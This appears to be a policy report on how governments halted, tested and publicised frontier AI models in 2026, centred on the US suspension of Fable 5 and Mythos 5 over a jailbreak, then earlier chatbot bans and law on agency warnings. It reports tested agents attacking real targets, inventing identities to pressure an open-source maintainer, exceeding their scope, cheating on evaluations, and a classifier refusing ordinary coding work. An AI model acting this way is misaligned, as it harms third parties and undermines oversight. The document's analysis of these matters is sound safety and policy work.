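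The order applied to people inside the United States because, under the "deemed exports" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's country. A French engineer without permanent residence in Anthropic's San Francisco office would therefore need a licence, just as a customer in Paris would. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had disabled both models for all customers. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

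The government seems to have wanted a full halt, although on paper Anthropic could have kept serving any American whose citizenship it could confirm. Albergotti writes that the company "chose" to withdraw the models completely. But when Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline and called Lutnick that night, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If the official is right, the nationality rule was just the legal means of achieving a full halt. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the doubts about the order's legal basis.

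### What evidence did the government have, and what did it share?

The government had Amazon's report, the calls from other companies and some testing of its own. The White House asked the NSA to review Amazon's findings, and the NSA concluded that users could remove the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it saw that the problem needed attention. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and Lutnick's letter, so any testing before the order must have been quick. Neither account explains what the testers tried or how far they got.

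Jeffrey Kessler gave the fullest on-the-record statement in July. He heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is also in the Commerce Department. He confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to.

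Kessler's answer does not establish that CAISI examined this jailbreak before the letter went out. He may have meant the government's earlier work helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Officials could have known a lot about the model's hacking ability on 12 June but very little about what the Amazon technique added.

Anthropic received almost none of this evidence. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specifics and officials had only described one narrow jailbreak verbally. The company had to infer which report had prompted the order. The public had even less information. Just Security noted at the time that the government had not published the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

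Albergotti, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. If the suspicion did drive the decision, a better classifier on Fable 5 would have done little to address that concern.

### How the models came back

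Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, so it had to make more. The heads of the agencies involved then approved the changes one after another.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense if the main worry was who could use the model, since Anthropic knew its Mythos customers by name.

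Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Frenkel and Swanson. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. At that point, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations, and Anthropic was negotiating access for its other partners.

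Other developers had reason to pay attention. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. GPT-5.6 was on hold in early July while OpenAI held daily technical talks with officials. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to use if they stay out of the review that Trump's executive order describes as voluntary. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

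### What did later testing find?

Anthropic ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. It says that many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anyone could have got these results from a product that the government had left on the market.

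This is good evidence that Amazon's examples did not reveal an unusual ability, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. Amazon's researchers used known or planted flaws, which may be easy to find. A prompt that gets Fable 5 to repair and exploit easy flaws might also work on difficult ones in real systems, where weaker models would fail. Anthropic says the technique opened up only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Trying the same prompts on much harder code would test that claim. If CAISI or the NSA did that, the result would be stronger evidence than either side's public statements.

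CAISI's conclusions are known mainly second-hand. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The US official gave a quite different account, in which CAISI rejected the first fixes. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a specific weakness. When the controls ended, it was not clear what had changed officials' minds, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

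The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The 99% figure does not measure how well the model resists other techniques, and Anthropic accepts that probably no model can be made immune to all jailbreaks.

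Anthropic says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and has promised to refine it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse at coding tasks and refused basic questions in biology. Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the first part, at least for this technique, and right about the second. Nobody has published figures on how much useful work the classifier blocks, so it is hard to say whether the extra safety justifies the loss.

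### Was the directive justified?

The best case for the suspension starts from Anthropic's own statements. The company had kept its first Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability, and it still says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from that ability, and outside researchers had got past some of them within days. Officials could not know in an afternoon whether the flaw in the safeguards was small. If it was large, attackers could have used it that weekend, and restoring the safeguards later would not have undone the damage. If the suspension was a mistake, customers would lose some time and Anthropic some money. The government says it asked for a voluntary pause first.

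The government's defenders can also point to the results. If CAISI and the NSA did reject Anthropic's first fixes, their testing led to better ones than the company would have shipped. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and began setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the channels where people report jailbreaks.

However, the public evidence shows Fable 5 doing what other available models could also do. Dozens of security experts made this point in an open letter, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The letter deserves only some weight, because Moussouris says the signatories she knew had not yet read Amazon's report. The signatories also wrote that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at hacking, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own description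 of them. Anthropic made the stronger argument that if a narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model, no frontier model could stay on the market, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to them.

The order was also poorly targeted. Mythos 5's partners already had the model with fewer safeguards, by design, so officials learned nothing new about those partners from a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The partners were using the model to find and repair flaws before attackers found them, and the order cut off their access for two weeks. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June shows that the Commerce Department could exempt named customers, and it could presumably have done so on 12 June.

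The secrecy made this worse, because Anthropic could not properly answer evidence it had not seen, and outsiders could not tell a security decision from a political one. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some restrictions on frontier models may be warranted, said the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic" raised serious questions about its motives. No public evidence proves that the motive was improper, but a short written statement of reasons would have made the accusation much easier to dismiss.

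From what is known, pausing Fable 5 for a few days looks defensible, because that would have been long enough to compare it with other models and try the technique on harder code. A pause of nearly three weeks is hard to justify unless the government found something worse in its own tests than Amazon did. Cutting off vetted defenders' access to Mythos 5 is even harder to justify unless the suspicion about China was well founded, and in that case officials should have raised it with Anthropic.

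The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. A regulator could use such a scale, but should not let a company score jailbreaks of its own model.

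### How did earlier halts begin and end?

In the best-known earlier halt, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. A data breach ten days earlier, which had exposed some users' conversations and payment details, prompted the order. The Garante also objected that OpenAI gave people no proper notice of how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. The Garante could establish most of this without testing the model, because anyone could see that the notice and the age check were missing.

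In April the Garante listed the changes OpenAI had to make, and the service returned on the 28th. OpenAI had added a fuller privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and a screen asking users to confirm their age. The Garante could check for itself that these existed. But the age screen relied on users telling the truth, and the Garante left proper age verification for later while its investigation continued.

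In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, with no end date. It had not shown that DeepSeek had misused anyone's data, and it acted largely because the companies would not give it the information it needed to check.

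South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission examined DeepSeek's app and found problems with its privacy policy and its transfer of data to third parties. DeepSeek accepted the commission's recommendation to suspend new downloads from 15 February, but people who already had the app could keep using it. The commission later found that DeepSeek had been sending the text of users' prompts to a Chinese company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

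Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same a day later. Both acted because users were getting Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, including images of children. The evidence was plain because the images were circulating on X. Malaysia's communications regulator said it had already sent the companies two notices, and that their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse.

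Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after X said it had added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X gave written commitments. It warned that it would block Grok again if the violations continued. Both governments promised to keep monitoring the service.

| Halt | Main evidence beforehand | Scope | Duration | Basis for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | A reported data breach; missing notices and age checks | All users in Italy | About four weeks | Changes the regulator could see, plus promises on age verification |
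| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | The companies' refusal to accept that EU law applied | Data of all users in Italy | No end date | None |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | The regulator's own examination of the app | New downloads only | About ten weeks | The regulator's inspection, plus changes by the company |
| Grok, Malaysia and Indonesia, 2026 | Images circulating in public | All users in each country | About two weeks in Malaysia, three in Indonesia | Company assurances, with monitoring afterwards |
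| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | Amazon's report and brief government tests | All users worldwide | Two weeks for some Mythos 5 users, nearly three for Fable 5 | Reported tests by CAISI and the NSA, plus commitments by Anthropic |

Only the American halt appears to have ended after a government tested a model's safeguards, and the only public sources for that are Anthropic and an anonymous official. South Korea's commission also did independent technical work, but it examined where the app sent data, which is much easier to establish than what a model can do. Italy let ChatGPT return after OpenAI made some visible changes and some promises.

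Malaysia and Indonesia relied most heavily on the company's assurances, even though these were the easiest to check. An official could have tested whether Grok would still undress people in photographs by uploading a picture of a consenting colleague and asking it to. Testing whether Fable 5 would help with a serious cyberattack, by contrast, takes specialists many hours.

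## How do authorities publicise concerns, and does publicity change what companies do?

An authority that lacks the power or the evidence to halt a model can still publish test results, announce an investigation, issue a warning, or publicly censure a company after finding wrongdoing. Studies from other industries show that publicity can change how companies behave, sometimes a great deal. But these studies mostly cover proven violations or measurements that anyone can repeat, and authorities rarely have either for a frontier model.

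| Practice | What the authority has established | Who does it | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results | What a model did under stated conditions | Testing bodies such as AISI and CAISI | The testing body, within any agreement with the developer |
| Announcing an investigation | That it wants information | US state attorneys general, the European Commission | The authority |
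| Issuing a warning | That a danger is credible enough for people to prepare | Security agencies and regulators | The authority |
| Censuring a company | That the company acted wrongly | Regulators that can find a breach of the law | The authority, although it may make the company publish a text too |

### What may AISI and CAISI publish?

AISI now publishes results about named American models. In an early set of results in May 2024, it identified the five models only by colours. Neither AISI nor the developers appear to have published their testing agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may delay a report, remove details or block it.

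AISI also has no stated duty to publish. When it changed its name in February 2025, it stopped giving "public accountability" as a reason for testing models and referred instead to keeping the public safe and secure, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. AISI tells the public what models did but leaves others to decide whether a model should be on sale. The British government presented AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report as data for decision makers, with no policy recommendations (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

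AISI has published findings that embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 covers a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times across seven models, after giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

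GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs, which leaves nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, for Mythos 5. This large gap may not reflect a real difference between the models, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, the code-sharing platform, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. The report is good evidence that Mythos 5 can behave this way, but it does little to establish how often it would.

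AISI disclosed these limits and its own mistakes. Some of its prompts wrongly led agents to believe they could not solve the task within the rules, and it had no monitoring designed to catch misbehaviour during a run. It could not say how likely the behaviour was outside testing, or whether the agents knew their targets were real. AISI discovered the problem on 28 July and published a week later, after notifying GitHub and contacting others affected. In October it followed up with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

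OpenAI published its own account of the same tests, noting that only two of the 19 events involved its model and attributing the rest to "another lab". A developer can always do this, which seems healthy because it gives readers a second version of events and gives AISI a reason to be accurate.

### Who tells the public first?

The case of GPT-6 Astra shows how much a developer can influence what people learn, even when it does not write the testing body's report. AISI tested the model before release and found that in 29.2% of simulated runs it carried out a complete supply-chain attack, hiding malicious code in software that other people would install. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally carried out the attack after AISI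 rewrote the instructions to say that only local, listed systems were in scope.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

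OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its findings on 28 September. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra "our most aligned model" and reported a new test of whether models exceed their intended scope when a task is hard or impossible. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Astra looked worse than Sol in AISI's test, but both results may be right because the two tests measured different things.

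The announcement left out the outside findings, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket, a company that sells software security, found them described in Astra's system card, the long technical document that accompanies a release. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the findings, but where few customers would look. For more than three weeks, anyone who wanted to know what the independent testers found had to rely on OpenAI's summary. AISI may have needed that time to finish its analysis, but publishing a short summary on launch day would have been more useful to people deciding whether to use the model.

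An institute that needs a developer's consent to test its models also has to consider whether an unwelcome report might lose it access to the next model. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI about a month after AISI published the report on Mythos 5. No public evidence links the two events, and the reported White House request is another possible reason. A legal right to test would remove the worry about losing access.

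CAISI's findings on American models are harder to see. The public knows CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards mainly second-hand. But CAISI and AISI jointly published an assessment of Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, and concluded that it trails the leading closed American models in hacking ability. An agency that publishes freely about foreign models but says little about domestic ones will struggle to persuade foreigners that its reports are impartial.

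Authorities do not always need publicity to get a company to act. In a collaboration with OpenAI, CAISI found flaws that let an attacker take over an AI agent's session and impersonate its user on other websites. The attack worked in about half of attempts. OpenAI says in *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. Private reporting works best for a specific flaw with a known fix, because publishing the flaw early would help attackers. It works less well when the developer disputes the finding or the fix is expensive.

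### Announcing an investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026. His office served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September and publicised it the next day, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A subpoena does not establish that a company did anything wrong. When an office announces one, people with evidence learn where to take it, and voters, who elect most US state attorneys general, can see that the office is acting.

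Some announcements read as though the investigation were already over. In August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena in an inquiry into OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" in the Hugging Face attack. MLex (2026) describes the purpose more neutrally, as determining whether OpenAI's controls and oversight broke Alabama's consumer protection laws. That wording would have given the public the same information without prejudging the outcome.

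Alabama had earlier joined a coalition of states demanding that OpenAI stop the tests behind the attack until it could run them safely. Pennsylvania's attorney general put the coalition at 15 states (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Even before the attack, New York's attorney general had served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, days after the company filed to go public (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). A company preparing to go public has good reason to care about such headlines. But when so many offices are investigating, investors learn little from one more announcement about how serious the problem is.

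These announcements do not seem to have made OpenAI much more forthcoming, at least on Bonta's account. In the lawsuit he filed in November, he alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, as Derek Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. If this is true, months of unfavourable publicity and a legal demand still got Bonta less information than he wanted.

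### Warning people about what models can do

On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a warning alongside new AISI results. AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

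AISI listed many reasons for caution. It had removed the models' safeguards, there was no security team to respond to the attack, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

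The NCSC nevertheless urged organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, take old systems offline if they cannot protect them, and fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but organisations that followed it would be safer from ordinary criminals even if AISI's test overstated the danger. The NCSC could therefore give the advice without showing that GPT-6.2 Astra was unsafe to sell.

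The warning included no request for OpenAI to act, and the model had already been on sale for two weeks, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that customers received one with stricter safeguards. The British prime minister saw the results before the public did, and before he spoke on the Monday about the need to keep AI under human control.

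A warning like this can also work as an advertisement, because the ability that makes a frontier model dangerous, unlike a car's faulty brakes, is often what customers are paying for. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* opens with five months of work by AISI and a model that broke in on its first try, with the fastest run costing about $50. The article mentions that the tested models lacked the public version's guardrails, but a company that wants an AI to find flaws in its own network might still reasonably read it as a recommendation.

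### Censure, and who has to publish it

The Garante, the Italian authority behind the 2023 ChatGPT order, went furthest in using publicity as a penalty. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI over ChatGPT. It found OpenAI at fault on the main points it had raised in 2023: the legal basis for training, openness with users and age checks. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with the content to be agreed with the Garante (Nairametrics, 2024, *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT*). The campaign was meant to explain how ChatGPT used people's data and what rights they had over it.

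The campaign could have reached people whom a press release might miss, since many people whose data OpenAI had used were not its customers and had no reason to follow the Garante's announcements. OpenAI would have had to pay for the campaign, and the Garante could have stopped OpenAI from turning it into an advertisement.

The Court of Rome suspended the decision on 21 March 2025, and the Garante later removed it from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). On 18 March 2026 the court annulled both the fine and the campaign order. *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), by OpenAI's lawyers Wilson Sonsini, announced a complete victory. But the court ruled only on jurisdiction, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the rules, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data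 Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains.

The public never learned whether the Garante's main accusations were right. The fine had made news around the world fifteen months earlier, and taking the decision off a website could not undo that. People who heard only that OpenAI had won might also wrongly think the court had cleared it. An authority that publicises a finding should publicise the outcome of any appeal just as willingly. The Garante did at least publish a notice about the judgment, which appears in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

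Japan relies on publicity even more, because its AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no fines. Article 16 requires the government to analyse cases in which improper AI development or use has harmed people's rights and interests. The government can then give companies guidance, advice and information, and take other necessary measures. When the Act passed, press reports said this would let the government name companies in serious cases. The article does not mention naming, though, so the power depends on a broad reading of "information" or "other necessary measures".

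The Act also does not say how strong the evidence must be before the government names a company, or whether the company must have a chance to respond. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with the government's measures but sets no penalty for refusing. A Japanese company that depends on good relations with ministries would probably cooperate anyway, but foreign developers may have less to lose by refusing.

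China's generative AI measures list public criticism as a penalty. Britain's AISI cannot impose such a penalty, because Britain has no frontier AI law that a developer could break.

### What do studies of publicity find?

The strongest evidence that naming a company can change behaviour comes from American workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with large safety penalties, usually at least $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used that cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a penalty just below $40,000 is probably much like one with a penalty just above it, but usually only the second gets a press release. If nearby workplaces then behave differently in the two cases, the press release is the likely cause.

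Johnson found that after OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, inspectors recorded 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries also fell. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as one press release. The evidence suggests that employers worried about how their workers would react, since workers who learn about dangerous conditions may organise, demand higher pay or leave.

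Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how companies' share prices changed when British financial regulators announced penalties against them. The regulators did not normally announce a case until they had set the penalty, so investors learned about the wrongdoing and the punishment together. On average, damage to the companies' reputations reduced their market value by about nine times the amount they paid in fines.

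Share prices fell when a company had wronged its customers or investors, but companies that had harmed third parties suffered no reputational loss, and their share prices may even have risen slightly. Investors seem to have expected customers to leave a company for cheating them, but not for cheating somebody else.

The closest study to AI testing is *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. An earlier audit, Gender Shades, had tested how well commercial software could identify a person's gender from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. It named three companies whose products did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

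| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions and improved a lot. Amazon's error rate was still higher than Microsoft's had been before the first audit. This fits the idea that being named led companies to improve, but doesn't prove it. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they might have been improving too, and the named companies might have planned their updates anyway. Amazon also disputed the results, arguing in part that the researchers had tested an outdated version.

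Newer evidence on AI developers is less encouraging. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) scored developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers had asked the companies to submit reports themselves. It was down to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The researchers had changed the companies and questions, so the averages are only roughly comparable. Even so, companies that disclosed more under public scoring evidently did not feel obliged to continue.

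### Do these results apply to frontier AI?

Matthew Johnson's finding probably applies in part to frontier AI. Developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety. If a report showed that their employer had ignored a serious danger, some might leave or refuse to work on a project. But OSHA's press releases told workers about risks to their own bodies, which gave them a more direct reason to react. The releases also followed completed inspections that had resulted in penalties, whereas an AISI report does not establish that a company broke the law.

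The British results suggest that investors might not punish OpenAI much for an attack on Hugging Face, because the victim was another company and OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data or its products. AISI's September findings may worry customers more, since a business that uses an agent to test its own network might be liable for the damage if the agent attacked somebody else's. Authorities that want publicity to put market pressure on developers should therefore explain what a finding means for the people who buy the model.

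Customers also need a better alternative if publicity is to make them switch. Raji and Buolamwini's table gave them an obvious reason to prefer Microsoft to Amazon. AISI found in July that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least some of the time on its hacking evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Publishing that result informs people about the technology but gives them little reason to prefer one developer to another.

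Facial analysis was also much easier to test. The photographs had known answers, so a company could run the same set again, and a higher score probably reflected a real improvement. With a frontier model, a higher score may only mean that the model recognised the test. Astra scored perfectly on the scope test that OpenAI designed in response to the Hugging Face attack, but that result did not carry over to AISI's simulations.

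Six days after launch, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The correction was useful, but OpenAI has not said whether outside criticism prompted it.

None of the older studies deals with the risk that a warning will advertise a model's power, because nobody buys a product for its safety violations or errors. No published study seems to have measured whether official warnings increase demand for frontier models. An authority can reduce the risk by describing what the model did wrong before what it achieved. For example, "The model attacked systems it had no permission to touch" is a less attractive headline for OpenAI than "the model solved our hardest test", even when both are true.

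AISI could test whether its publicity works by copying Raji and Buolamwini's design. It would run its supply-chain test on new models from OpenAI and from developers it has not yet named, then repeat it after publication. If the attack rate fell mainly at the named companies, publicity would be a plausible cause. AISI would have to use fresh scenarios each time, because a developer could train its models to pass the published ones. It would also need access to every developer's models, which it currently has no power to demand.

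## What must an authority establish before it warns the public or condemns a company?

An authority may usually warn the public before it has proved a danger, provided it has checked the facts as carefully as it can and admits what it does not know. It needs more to accuse a company of breaking the law, and in the EU it generally cannot publish such an accusation without a formal finding that the company can challenge in court. American agencies are freer to speak, and companies there have few ways to get a court to review a damaging statement. The leading cases are about wine, meat, cartels and books, so applying them to AI models involves some guesswork.

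### Why a warning can be harder to fight than an order

A company that receives a formal order normally gets advance notice, a chance to respond and often written reasons. In *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973), the American law professor Ernest Gellhorn pointed out that a press release can do the same damage as an order without any of these protections. A court that later finds the release wrong cannot make customers forget it.

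His main example is a news conference on 9 November 1959, shortly before Thanksgiving. The US health secretary, Arthur Flemming, urged people not to buy cranberries from Washington and Oregon because they might contain a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats. He would not say that berries from other states were safe, and told a reporter that he would not eat any himself over the holiday. Growers could not sell most of the crop. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later cleared 33.6 million pounds of cranberries and seized a little over 300,000 pounds, or about 1% of what it had tested. The government eventually paid the growers roughly $9 million.

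Gellhorn considered the warning questionable at best. The growers were cooperating, and the FDA could have gone to court to seize the contaminated berries.

He also objected that agencies used publicity to get powers Congress had not given them. The FDA could not order a food recall at the time, but after the cranberry affair the threat of a public warning was usually enough to make a company recall a product "voluntarily". In 1971 the Cost of Living Council, which ran President Nixon's wage and price freeze, wanted companies to stop raising dividends, which the freeze did not cover. It publicised telegrams summoning the heads of six firms to Washington and told them they would have no practical chance to rebut the story. All six gave in within days, although two of them had not raised their dividends.

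The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, had commissioned Gellhorn's research. ACUS's *Adverse Agency Publicity* (Recommendation 73-1, 1973) recommends that each agency publish rules on when and how it will issue damaging statements. The statements should be factual and avoid disparaging language. If a statement rests on limited grounds, such as an untested allegation, the agency should say so prominently. It should give the company advance notice where practicable, with time to prepare a reply. If the company can prevent the harm by stopping a practice at once, the agency should give it the chance to do so before going public.

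The recommendation is not binding, and Gellhorn did not want agencies to stay silent about serious and imminent dangers. ACUS (2015), a committee draft, extended the same approach to online databases.

### What may a government say before it is sure?

The most useful answer comes from the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 26 June 2002*, usually called the Glykol decision. In 1985 the federal government learned that some wines on sale contained diethylene glycol, an industrial chemical, and published a list of the wines and their bottlers. Two companies on the list sued over lost sales and damaged reputations, and the court rejected their complaints.

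The court held that the constitutional freedom to run a business does not protect a company from accurate, objective information that the government has authority to publish. It also held that the companies' reputations and expected sales were not constitutionally protected property.

The court said that when the accuracy of information is still uncertain, the government must first investigate as carefully as its sources allow and, where appropriate, hear the companies affected. If doubt remains, it may still publish when the public interest requires it, for instance because consumers are at risk. It should then describe the remaining uncertainty so that people can decide for themselves how to respond. It must also avoid disparaging language and publish no more than people need to know.

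The court did not have to apply this rule to a disputed fact, because everyone agreed that the listed wines contained the chemical. But the chemical's health effects at low doses were unclear, and the government had not tested every wine. It handled the gap in testing well by printing a notice that other wine with the same label and bottler might be free of the chemical.

The decision limits statements that substitute for a ban or another restrictive measure in both aim and effect. The court called such a statement a "functional equivalent", and the government must meet the legal requirements for the measure the statement replaces. A minister could still report that a model's safeguards had failed a test. But if the minister urged every bank and hospital to drop the model in order to force it off the market, a court might treat the statement as a ban.

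Ruge (2002) writes in *Between Law and Necessity* that the court had ignored almost unanimously harsh criticism of an earlier ruling on government warnings. One objection is that the court derived the power to warn from the government's general task of leading the country rather than from a statute, which would have set clearer limits. Rossi describes earlier case law in which a well-founded suspicion of danger could sometimes justify a federal warning that named the source.

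The Glykol ruling covers statements by the federal government, while German agencies issue warnings under their own statutes. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) may warn about an IT product when there are sufficient indications that it endangers security. In March 2022 it advised users to replace antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It had not identified a specific technical flaw, but argued that the Russian state could force the company to misuse the software. The higher administrative court in Münster upheld the warning the next month. For a frontier model, a BSI warning looks more practical than a minister's statement, because the BSI's statute sets a threshold for issuing one and generally requires the agency to inform the manufacturer first.

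### When may an authority name the company?

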